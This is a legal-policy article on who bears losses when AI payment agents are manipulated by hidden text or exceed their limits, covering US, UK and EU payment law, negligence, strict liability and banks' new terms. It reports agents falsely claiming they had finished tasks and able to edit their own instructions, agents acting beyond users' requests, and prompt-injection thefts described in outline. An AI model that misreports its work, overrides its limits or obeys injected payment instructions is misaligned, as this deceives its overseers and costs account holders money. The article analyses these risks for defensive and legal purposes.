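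If a jury assigned 20% of the $990,000 loss to the provider and the rest to the travel company, the provider would be responsible for $198,000 and the travel company for $792,000. In some states each defendant owes only its own share. In others the customers can collect the full amount from either defendant, so they could still recover it from the provider if the theft had bankrupted the travel company. This assumes the provider owed the customers a duty of care, but the economic loss rule may mean it did not.

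### Records, replays and the burden of proof

An expert can test whether a missing filter would have prevented a theft by replaying the attack with and without it. Suppose the agent pays the thief in 90 of 100 replays without the filter and 20 of 100 with it. The filter would then have stopped about 78% of the successful attacks, enough to satisfy the usual standard of proof. A single replay would prove little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. The expert needs the false hotel email and the agent's original model version, instructions and stored memory, but the provider may have retired that version before the trial. The expert can calculate the effect of a spending cap without replays, because the payment tool applies the cap by arithmetic.

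The agent's own account of events is poor evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents that could send email and run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. These agents could also edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. A deployer therefore needs to keep a record of every tool call and approval where its agent cannot alter it.

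The deployer usually holds these records, and customers cannot demand them until their lawsuit is far enough along. Even public authorities can struggle to get them. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", public blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

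Existing law gives claimants limited help when records are missing. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If it loses electronic records, a federal judge may tell jurors to presume that they were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule does not help a claimant if the company never kept a log.

In June 2026 Yao proposed going further by requiring whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. A court could treat missing or self-serving logs as evidence of a defective design, infer that the full records would have hurt the company, or shift the burden of proof. Customers ordinarily lose if nobody can tell whether a filter would have stopped the theft, but under Yao's proposal the company would lose instead.

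The case for the proposal is that the deployer can keep a log cheaply and the customer cannot keep one. Without some penalty, a company could also improve its legal position by recording less. But fully shifting the burden of proof could make a company pay for losses it did not cause. If the missing filter would have stopped only 27% of successful attacks, a company with poor records might still owe the whole loss unless it could produce test results showing how weak the filter was. It would be fairer to let the jury infer only what the missing log would have recorded. If the travel company had deleted the hotel's email, for instance, a jury could presume that the filter would have caught it, but the customers would still have to prove that reasonable care required a filter.

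## When an agent's payment counts as authorised

An account holder can sometimes recover stolen money without proving that anyone was careless. Payment law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union usually makes the bank or card issuer bear most of the loss from an unauthorised payment, meaning one that the account holder did not approve in the legal sense. If the payment counts as authorised, the bank generally owes nothing, and the account holder must find the thief or sue the deployer for negligence.

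Suppose a woman lets an agent pay her household bills from her checking account, and $2,000 goes to a stranger. If the payment was unauthorized and she reports it promptly, she loses at most $50. If it was authorized, she loses all $2,000 unless she can prove duty, breach and causation against the company behind the agent.

These rules protect only the holder of the account that the money left. In the travel company's case, that is the company itself, because its customers had already paid it voluntarily. The customers still need a claim in contract or negligence, but the company may be able to pay them only if it recovers its loss from its bank.

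Money can leave an account wrongly in four main ways:

- **Stolen credentials:** A thief copies the woman's card number or bank login, perhaps from the agent's logs, and makes the payment himself.
- **A manipulated agent:** Hidden text in a bill makes the agent pay the thief.
- **A misread instruction:** She asks for a good hotel in New York, and the agent books one that costs far more than she expected.
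- **Exceeded limits:** She tells the agent never to pay more than $300, and it pays $2,000.

The bank may be unable to tell these cases apart, since each time it receives an order with valid credentials.

### Bank accounts of American consumers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it, cover debit cards and most electronic payments from consumers' accounts. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, sets out the limits on consumers' liability. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of finding out is liable for at most $50, and after that the limit is $500. A consumer who does not report the theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it can lose whatever the thief takes after those 60 days. If the consumer and the bank disagree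 about whether a payment was authorized, the bank has to prove that it was.

Consumers keep this protection even if they are careless. Someone who writes a PIN on a debit card is liable for no more than these amounts if a thief uses the card. Most disputes are therefore about who made the payment and with what authority.

A transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person her card or login, the transfer does not count as unauthorized unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2016) applies this exception even to a family member or co-worker who "exceeds the authority given". A father who lends his son a debit card to buy $40 of groceries bears the loss if the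 son spends $2,000.

The case of an agent that ignores a $300 limit looks much like the son's. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls it "largely settled" that users generally answer for payments made with credentials they have shared, whether with a person or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, although its members would gain if Goodwin were right. It asks whether giving an agent access triggers the exception at all, and what happens if a criminal has compromised the agent.

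### Whether software is a "person"

The doubt comes from the word "person", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* defines as a natural person or an organization. Software is neither, so the woman could argue that she never gave her login to a "person" and that the exception does not apply.

The bank has a good answer, because the word "person" also appears in the definition of an unauthorized transfer, which requires a person other than the consumer to have initiated the payment. If the agent is not a person and nobody else was involved, then she made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. She would then lose even if the exception did not apply.

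The company behind the agent, however, is a person. A consumer who connects a bank account to Dots has arguably given OpenAI access to it, and a court could apply the exception to OpenAI without deciding whether software is a person. That question matters most for an open-source agent that a consumer runs on her own computer.

She has a stronger case if a thief manipulated the agent, because the thief is a person and she never gave him access. Under Regulation E, a card or login is an access device, which the CFPB defines as a "card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account". An agent that can pay from the account arguably fits that definition. A thief who takes control of it with hidden text would then resemble one who steals a debit card, and the bank would have to refund her.

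If a thief tricked an agent into sending money, the bank would compare the agent to a customer whom a con artist has talked into paying. Banks generally treat such payments as authorised because the customer initiated them. A stolen card seems a closer comparison, since the account holder made no decision about the payment, but the thief never had her login and only supplied text to the agent. American courts do not appear to have ruled on the point.

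If courts treated agents as access devices, banks would bear the losses from theft and consumers would bear the losses from their agents' own mistakes. This division makes some sense, because a bank's fraud checks can flag an unfamiliar payee but cannot detect that an agent booked the wrong kind of hotel. But it would make banks pay for the weaknesses of agents they did not choose and cannot inspect.

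Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they may have to pay for mistakes too, such as when an agent uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. He notes that the customer would have to show that she received no benefit, which is hard if the food is delivered. A customer gets no benefit from money sent to a thief, so this condition separates many misread instructions from thefts. Regulation E also lets consumers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, but a bank that carried out the order exactly as received can reply that it made no error.

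Some deployers owe refunds themselves. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a "financial institution" includes any company, bank or not, that holds a consumer's account, or that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A deployer that offers consumers a wallet with a built-in payment agent could fit this description, and would then have to refund unauthorized payments within the limits of Regulation E, however good its security was. It would also struggle to hold the customer liable for its agent's mistakes, because a consumer has no liability for erroneous or fraudulent transfers that an institution's employee initiates. The reason for that rule applies equally to software that the institution chose and controls, even though an agent is not an employee.

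Much of the money that agents handle may fall outside these protections. Regulation E does not cover purchases of shares through a broker, and the Consumer Bankers Association says it is an open question whether the regulation applies to cryptocurrency. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to interpret the regulation as covering some digital currencies, but withdrew the proposal that May.

### Credit cards and apparent authority

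The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorized. Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorized if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The regulation has no exception for access that the cardholder gave to someone else.

Actual authority is what the cardholder permitted, and implied authority covers whatever that permission reasonably includes. Apparent authority exists if the cardholder's own conduct leads a seller to reasonably believe that someone may use the card, even if the cardholder has privately forbidden it.

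In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), Towers had given a pilot a credit card to buy fuel for a corporate jet but, by its own account, did not allow him to use it for charter flights. He charged $89,025 in connection with charters. The Second Circuit held Towers liable for the full sum because handing the pilot the card gave fuel sellers, who knew nothing of the private restriction, good reason to think he was allowed to use it.

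A shop that receives a valid payment token from a shopping agent is in much the same position as the fuel sellers. If the woman told her agent to find a shirt but not buy one, and it bought one anyway, she would probably owe the money because the shop could not have known about her instruction. She would have a stronger case if the shop had manipulated the agent with hidden text in a product page. The shop could not then reasonably believe that she approved the purchase, so the agent should have no apparent authority towards it. A manipulated agent may therefore cost her less if it used a credit card than if it used her bank account, where she would have to overcome the access exception.

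Credit cards also have an advantage when there is no theft, because a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

The card networks go beyond the statutes by promising cardholders no liability for unauthorized payments, but that promise does not cover a payment that counts as authorized. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling disputes, reports that Visa rules dated 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for what an agent's provider does. Such a rule could narrow the network's own promise but not the protection in federal law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also voids any waiver of a consumer's rights under it, which limits the effect of terms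 such as those described in PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

### Business accounts and agreed security procedures

The travel company has none of the consumer protections of Regulation E. Its wire transfers and similar payments come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. The main rule moves the loss from the bank to the customer, even for a payment that nobody at the company approved, if three conditions hold:

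- The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders.
- The procedure was a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorized orders.
- The bank accepted the order in good faith, followed the procedure, and obeyed any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders it could accept.

A judge, not a jury, decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, its usual payments (their size, type and frequency), the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. If the customer refused a reasonable procedure, chose another, and agreed in writing to be bound by orders made under it, the law treats the chosen procedure as reasonable.

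Even if the conditions hold, a company can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not work through anyone the company had entrusted with payments, and did not get in through its systems or with information from a source it controlled. Whether the company was at fault doesn't matter. This is very hard to prove when the agent runs on the travel company's own system and holds its login.

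Article 4A is meant to be the only law governing the situations it covers, so a company usually cannot avoid the outcome it sets by suing its bank for negligence. The *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists agreed security procedures among the grounds for attributing an agent's payment to its user.

Two appeals courts reached opposite results under these rules. In *Patco Construction Co. v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves had the correct login and security answers for the account of Patco, a small builder in Maine. They made six payments totalling $588,851 over several days in May 2009, of which the bank blocked or recovered $243,407. Patco normally used online banking for payroll, on Fridays and from its own office. The bank's software gave the thieves' payments exceptionally high risk scores, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or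 called Patco. The bank also asked the security questions for every payment above $1, which gave malicious software on a customer's computer more chances to record the answers.

The First Circuit held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. It reversed a judgment for the bank and sent the case back without deciding whether Patco had met its own obligations. The bank later settled, repaying the missing $345,444 with interest.

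In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the customer, Choice, was a Missouri company that held other people's money during property sales. In March 2010 a thief used malicious software to get an employee's login and wired $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered dual control, in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Choice had declined it in writing, and later explained that often only one person was in the office. It had also declined a daily limit on transfers.

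The Eighth Circuit held that Choice had to bear the loss, because dual control would have been reasonable for it and it had knowingly accepted the risk of doing without it. The court also let the bank pursue Choice for legal fees under their contract.

A company that gives an agent payment authority risks repeating Choice's mistake, because the agent is meant to make payments without anyone approving each one. If the travel company turns off its bank's dual control so that the agent can work alone, the bank will cite *Choice Escrow*. If the agent suddenly sends $1 million to a new payee and nobody at the bank acts on the software's alert, the company will cite *Patco*. The company would probably have no argument over a stream of $100 thefts, since they would not look unusual among 5,000 payments a month.

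The third condition gives deployers a way to protect themselves. A cap or allowlist in the company's own software restricts only the agent. If the company also gives the bank the same limit as a written instruction, the bank can no longer rely on the security procedure for a payment outside that limit. The instruction must reach the bank in time for the bank to act on it and must not conflict with the written agreement between the bank and the company, so a company should give the instruction before it switches the agent on.

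### British and European rules

Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that, under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider, normally by entering a PIN or passing a fingerprint or face check. Someone who passes the check is ordinarily bound even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. The provider must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Otherwise, the customer bears at most the first £35.

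Britain has no direct equivalent of the American access exception. If a British customer shares a login with an agent and then disputes a payment, the questions are whether she consented to that payment and, if not, whether sharing the login was grossly negligent. Coyle cites a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, that giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN could make the payments authorised. But the ombudsman often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud. A customer whose agent broke a clear limit therefore has a better chance of winning the dispute in Britain than under Regulation E.

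British and EU rules also require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means two independent checks, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. A provider that fails to apply it when required generally has to refund the customer. The requirement suits agents badly, because a customer who approves every payment loses much of the agent's convenience, while one who approves a series in advance may have consented to any payment the agent later makes in that series.

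Coyle thinks a payment may remain legally authorised even if a thief deceived the agent into making it and the customer exercised no judgment at the time. A British scheme reimburses many people whom fraudsters trick into approving transfers, but its concepts are based on a person being deceived.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a woman to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that Barclays had no duty to refuse the payments, because she had authorised them herself. The court distinguished this from a case where a human agent gives the order while defrauding the account holder. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that kind of fraud must check with the account holder before it pays. An AI agent manipulated by a thief is not dishonest, but its order, like a dishonest agent's, departs from what the account holder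 wants. A victim could therefore argue that a bank that saw clear warning signs should have checked.

The EU's current rules, from a 2015 directive, resemble the British ones and cap the customer's share of the loss at €50. A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the directive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed on it in November 2025, but it will apply only after formal adoption and a long transition period, so the directive still governs payments in December 2026.

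According to the Parliament's summary of the agreement, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters will count as unauthorised, and the payment provider will have to refund it in full. A customer could argue that a thief who hides text in an invoice has altered the agent's payment. The provider would answer that the agent created the order and nobody changed it afterward. The negotiators were mainly concerned with deceived people, such as customers called by someone posing as their bank.

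### What a signed mandate proves

Many disputes over authorisation depend on evidence of what the account holder approved. Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provide some of that evidence. A valid signature proves that someone with the user's key signed that exact text, but not that the text reflected the user's wishes, since a prompt injection may have influenced it before it was signed.

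How much a mandate proves depends on when the user signs it. If she signs the finished cart, the mandate records the item, price and seller. If she signs only a set of limits and leaves the agent to shop alone, it records what she allowed, but the agent's choice within those limits remains open to dispute.

| What happened | What a valid mandate would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
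| A thief stole credentials | The customer's key signed the order | Whether the customer or the thief used the key |
| A thief manipulated the agent | The payment was within the signed limits | Why the agent chose that payee |
| The agent misread an instruction | The limits that the customer signed | Whether they matched the customer's original request |
| The agent exceeded its limits | The payment broke the signed limits | Which company should have stopped it, and who pays |

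*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used a general permission that the user granted weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy stayed in the provider's system.

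Luitel proposes giving each task a unique reference number that appears in every company's records and in a signed statement of the task's limits. The retailer would compare the purchase with those limits before accepting it. The user would approve the limits in a structured form, and the provider would also keep the user's original words so that an investigator could check for mistakes in translating them into the form. AP2 meets some of these requirements, but Luitel notes that it does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence or who bears the loss.

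Under Regulation E, a consumer may not get a refund even with a mandate showing that the agent broke a $300 limit. The mandate could prove only that the agent exceeded its authority, and the access exception makes the consumer liable when it does. The same mandate would be much more useful in a negligence claim against the deployer, because it would show that the deployer's system had the limit on record and still allowed the payment.

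### The custodial user agent bill

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026 to cover software that acts for consumers on large online platforms. An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "custodial user agent" as a software agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with such a platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform counts as large if it has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

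Under the draft, these platforms would have to let users delegate shopping decisions and account settings to agents whose providers had registered with the FTC. The agents, and in practice their providers, would take on several duties:

- An agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must not manage a user's purchases or financial accounts in a way that causes reasonably foreseeable harm or departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
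- It must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request.
- It must not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission.

Neither terms of service nor the user's consent could waive these duties. The FTC would enforce them and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. NIST would identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated limited authority to an agent and for recording what the agent did with it.

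The duty of prudent care resembles the standard in negligence. A provider that let its agent send $2,000 to a thief despite a $300 limit would have trouble showing that it had met the duty. But the bill would leave the main questions about payments unresolved. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that it does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent acts without authority. According to Luitel, it also does not expressly require records that connect a user's instruction to the final payment across all the companies involved. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in July that the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee.

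Congress has heard several views on what should fill the gap. At a House hearing in June, Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, said that agents' payments raise questions "just beginning to be investigated and considered", according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). In August the National Consumer Law Center (2026) wrote that consumer protection law "plainly applies" whether or not a company uses AI, and urged lawmakers to watch how it works for agents. On 2 December the payments company FIS told another House hearing that liability should follow the existing rules of whichever payment system the agent used, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). Congress would then not have to write a new code, but consumers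 would still not know whether they lose the protection of Regulation E by giving an agent access to a bank account.

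## Making the operator of the exploited system pay

A theft victim may be unable to recover the money under either payment law or negligence if the payment counts as authorized and the deployer took reasonable care. A stricter rule, "your vulnerability, your responsibility", would make the operator of the exploited system bear the loss however careful it had been. Suppose the travel company had capped its agent's payments to new payees, and a new kind of injection still cost its customers $10,000. The company would probably owe them nothing in negligence, but the full $10,000 under this rule.

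Lawyers call this strict liability. The claimant must still prove that the loss came through the defendant's system, but doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. Careless companies would also pay slightly more than under a negligence rule. If the travel company had no cap and lost $1 million, a negligence claim would cover only the $990,000 that a cap would have saved, while strict liability would cover all of it.

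Product liability is often strict too, but it falls on the maker or seller of a defective product, not on the company that uses it. The claimant has to prove the defect. For an alleged design defect, many American courts ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to the Hand test.

The slogan also sounds like "code is law", the view of some crypto users that people may keep whatever a program lets them take. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. Most of the network agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the money, but a minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. Investors bear such a loss under "code is law", whereas under "your vulnerability, your responsibility"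 the fund's operator would have had to repay them, provided a court could identify an operator.

### Which system the thief exploited

The rule gives a clear answer only if a single system failed. In an earlier example, a customer gave a trading service's agent access to $50,000, although the strategy needed only $5,000, and a thief stole it all. If the thief used hidden text, there are four candidates:

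| Weakness | Who would pay | That party's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed the hidden text | Model provider | It did not decide how much money the agent could reach |
| The agent had no withdrawal limit | Trading service | It could not repair the model |
| The account held ten times what the strategy needed | Customer | The customer could not inspect the agent |
| The exchange sent $50,000 to a new address without asking | Payment provider | The order carried valid credentials |

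In actual thefts, too, it is hard to say whose system was exploited. In the Grok case, the thief used xAI's chatbot to reach Bankr's payment agent, so each company could blame the other's system. In the Bybit theft, the altered web page belonged to Safe, but Bybit's staff signed the transaction.

Lawmakers adopting the rule would therefore have to define the operator in advance. The most workable definition is the party that sets the agent's payment authority, because someone always sets it, whichever flaw the thief uses. For the travel company and the trading service, that party is the deployer. But a Robinhood customer who connects an outside agent and turns off approvals sets at least part of that authority, so even this definition could make a consumer pay.

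### The case for charging the deployer

The main argument for charging the deployer comes from the law professor Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should place a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he proposed that courts ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. A court then does not have to work out for itself whether avoiding the accident was worth the cost.

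The travel company fits this description well. It knows how much money its agent can reach and how many strangers' emails the agent reads, and only it can cap the agent's payments. Its customers may not know the agent exists. Its bank sees what looks like an ordinary hotel bill, and the model provider doesn't know whether the model controls $200 or $1 million.

However, the deployer is not always the cheapest cost avoider. In *Patco*, the bank could have called Patco about its own software's warnings at almost no cost. A deployer in Patco's position could fairly object to bearing the whole loss.

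Another argument for strict liability is that it spares courts from judging security. A court would not have to decide whether the travel company's yearly chance of losing its balance was above 1.5%, and jurors' hindsight would matter less because they would not be judging the company's precautions. Users of the Nomad Bridge would have had to show only that thieves took their deposits through the bridge, without needing engineers' messages about testing as evidence. A court would still have to decide which system the thief exploited and how much of the loss came through it.

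The deployer would have to judge its own security instead. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that in a simple model, strict liability and negligence lead companies to take the same precautions. A travel company that has to pay for every theft will buy a $15,000 cap that saves it $39,600, just as it would under negligence if the court applied the Hand test correctly.

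Negligence and strict liability differ over losses that reasonable care does not prevent. Suppose an agent saves a trading service $20,000 a year in wages, but thieves take an average of $30,000 a year from its customers despite every worthwhile precaution. The service keeps the agent under negligence because the customers bear those thefts, but goes back to employees under strict liability because it would have to cover the thefts itself. Negligence law seldom addresses this problem, since courts usually consider how carefully a company did something, not how much of it the company should have done.

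Shavell's argument is strongest for victims who don't know about the risk. Customers who understand that an agent is dangerous will pay less for the service or avoid it, which discourages excessive use even without strict liability. Traders who deliberately choose an automated service may be able to respond to the risk in this way, but people who book a holiday and never learn that software pays the hotels can't.

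Strict liability can also make customers careless. A customer who expects a full refund has little financial reason to keep only $5,000 in the account. Shavell would let the deployer reduce or avoid payment if the customer was careless. This restores the customer's incentive to be careful, but the rule loses some of its simplicity because courts have to judge the customer's conduct. A narrow defense would keep most of that simplicity. For example, the deployer could reduce a refund only if the customer had ignored a specific warning about the balance.

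Supporters of strict liability also argue that the deployer should bear the losses because it profits from the agent. This is the weakest argument for singling out the deployer, though many people will find it fair. The model provider and the bank also earn money from the agent's work, and customers may get lower prices. Knowing who profits also does little to identify who could have stopped the thief.

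### When the deployer cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell described how a company that expects that a large accident would bankrupt it takes too few precautions, because it ignores the part of the loss it would never pay.

If the travel company had only $100,000 left to repay its customers after a theft of the whole $1 million, a 4% yearly risk would give it an expected liability of $4,000 a year, not $40,000. The cap costs $15,000 and would save the company only $3,600 a year, so the company wouldn't buy it, even though it would save customers far more. Under strict liability, the cap would be worth buying only if the company had more than $385,000 to lose. Under negligence, the threshold would be only slightly lower, at $375,000.

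Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring deployers to show, before an agent handles customers' money, that they can repay those customers. A company could do this with its own reserves, a bank guarantee or insurance. EU law already requires sellers of package holidays to protect customers' advance payments against the seller's insolvency. If the travel company were based in the EU, its customers would therefore depend less on its remaining assets.

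Such requirements favor large companies. OpenAI could absorb a $1 million theft, but the same theft might force a small travel agency to close, even if it had been careful. Shavell's reasoning implies that small deployers should stop using agents that cost customers more than they save. But other small deployers would have to stop only because no bank would guarantee their debts, and their customers would lose a useful service.

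Regulators could reduce this problem by basing the required reserve on the amount of money the agent can access. If the travel company kept only $25,000 in the agent's account, it would need to guarantee about that much, not $1 million. Small companies could then lower their required reserve by limiting the agent's funds, a safeguard they can afford.

### The model provider's share

A deployer that pays for every theft also pays for those caused by defects it did not create. The consulting firm Deloitte notes that banks adopting other companies' agents often cannot see how a model has been updated or how the agent's memory works. A deployer could test a model in June and unknowingly run a weaker version in July.

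The deployer can still influence this risk somewhat through its choice of model, since models differed greatly in Louck's tests. If deployers bore the losses, they would have good reason to pay more for resistant models, and providers would have good reason to improve theirs. But this works only if deployers can measure resistance and change providers, and a small travel company may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers.

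The case for making the provider pay is strongest when one faulty update exposes thousands of deployers on the same day. The provider can repair the model once for everyone, so it is probably the cheapest cost avoider for this kind of loss. But making it pay for every successful injection would go too far, because deployers would have less reason to cap payments and the provider would have to cover balances it cannot see or limit.

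A better arrangement would have the deployer repay the customer first and then recover part of the sum from the provider. The provider's share could depend on whether it had misdescribed the model's resistance to attack or weakened that resistance without telling deployers. The customer would not have to wait for the two companies to agree on their shares, but the deployer would need enough money to repay the full sum upfront.

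Product liability offers victims little help against providers. In the United States, the economic loss rule is again usually an obstacle to a product claim for stolen money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Under the Directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim merely because a hacker's attack also contributed to the damage.

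But the Directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and property or data they use exclusively for work is not covered. Under the preamble, pure economic loss does not by itself lead to liability. The Directive therefore almost certainly does not cover money that a deceived agent sends from a bank account.

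Stolen crypto is a slightly closer case because a claimant might argue that tokens are property or data. But a thief who transfers tokens neither damages nor destroys them, and the blockchain correctly records the new holder. The outcome could differ if an attacker made an agent delete the only copy of a customer's private key, because that would destroy data, and the Directive also covers financial losses that result from such damage. Most European victims of payment theft will still have to rely on payment law, contracts and national rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

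### The banks' terms for customers' agents

In November 2026, several American banks applied a similar rule to their own customers. Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online banking agreement. Citi cautions customers against using these agents and treats "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". Customers are responsible for monitoring the agent and, except where the law provides otherwise, for its misunderstandings, unintended actions and payments beyond its authority. The section does not apply to tools that Citi provides.

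If the login a customer gave to an agent is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi goes further and treats whatever anyone then does with it as authorized by the customer. Citi also disclaims any obligation to investigate, even if the payment contradicts the customer's instructions. If a thief copied a login from the agent's logs and took $2,000, the customer would bear the loss under this clause.

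The Electronic Fund Transfer Act probably prevents Citi from enforcing this clause in full against consumers, who never gave the thief access and cannot waive their rights under the Act. The clause may matter more to the small businesses that use the same agreement, although Article 4A limits how far a contract can change its rules on unauthorized payments. Even an unenforceable clause can save a bank money if customers believe it and never dispute the payment.

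Wells Fargo's updated online access agreement took effect on 24 November. The bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), states more firmly that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". According to Faisal, it covers about 70 million digital banking customers. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that customers are liable even when an agent exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise, and that the bank accepts no duty to check an agent's instructions.

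Both banks applied this principle before their terms covered AI. An earlier version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions* treated any access with valid codes as authorized. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, made customers responsible for what their human delegates did and counted the delegates' transactions as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend." The new terms extend this to software. But customers can question a human delegate beforehand and sue a dishonest one afterward. They can do neither with an AI agent, and its provider's terms may exclude liability.

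Other banks relied more on blocking agents. According to The Korea Daily, PNC restricted transfers and payments by agents it had not authorized, and in late October JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that used customers' logins. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean report, also names Citizens among the banks that tightened their rules. Citi had itself announced a block in October. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi did not let outside agents log in or make payments, though customers could share read-only account information through certain approved services.

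### Why the banks want customers to pay

The banks give security and unclear liability as their reasons. According to Albu, Bank of America said that it would restrict agents until it had worked out who was liable for their payments, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report that major banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, some apparently attempting actions their users had not requested. Axios relied on unnamed sources, so the report shows that banks were worried but not how often this happened.

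American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes how banks' defenses, designed for human customers, now have to deal with software that uses a customer's credentials.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that puts the average rate on American checking accounts at 0.1%, compared with 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, adds that the banks are tightening their terms while building AI assistants of their own. The security concerns may still be valid, but a bank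 with so much to lose may block more agents than security requires.

Calabresi's test only partly supports the banks' terms. Customers can avoid the risk by not connecting an agent, or limit it by connecting an account that holds little money. They cannot make the model harder to deceive, and Yan's experiment suggests that monitoring an agent is less effective than Citi assumes in its terms. The bank can notice a large transfer to a new payee, even if it cannot tell whether an agent or a person ordered it.

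The terms also leave out the deployer, which is not a party to the customer's contract with the bank. If hidden text deceives Dots or Muse, the customer pays first and then has to sue OpenAI or Meta, which owns the exploited system. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility too, according to The Korea Daily. His bank would benefit from that, but his position is closer to "your vulnerability, your responsibility" than Citi's and Wells Fargo's terms are.

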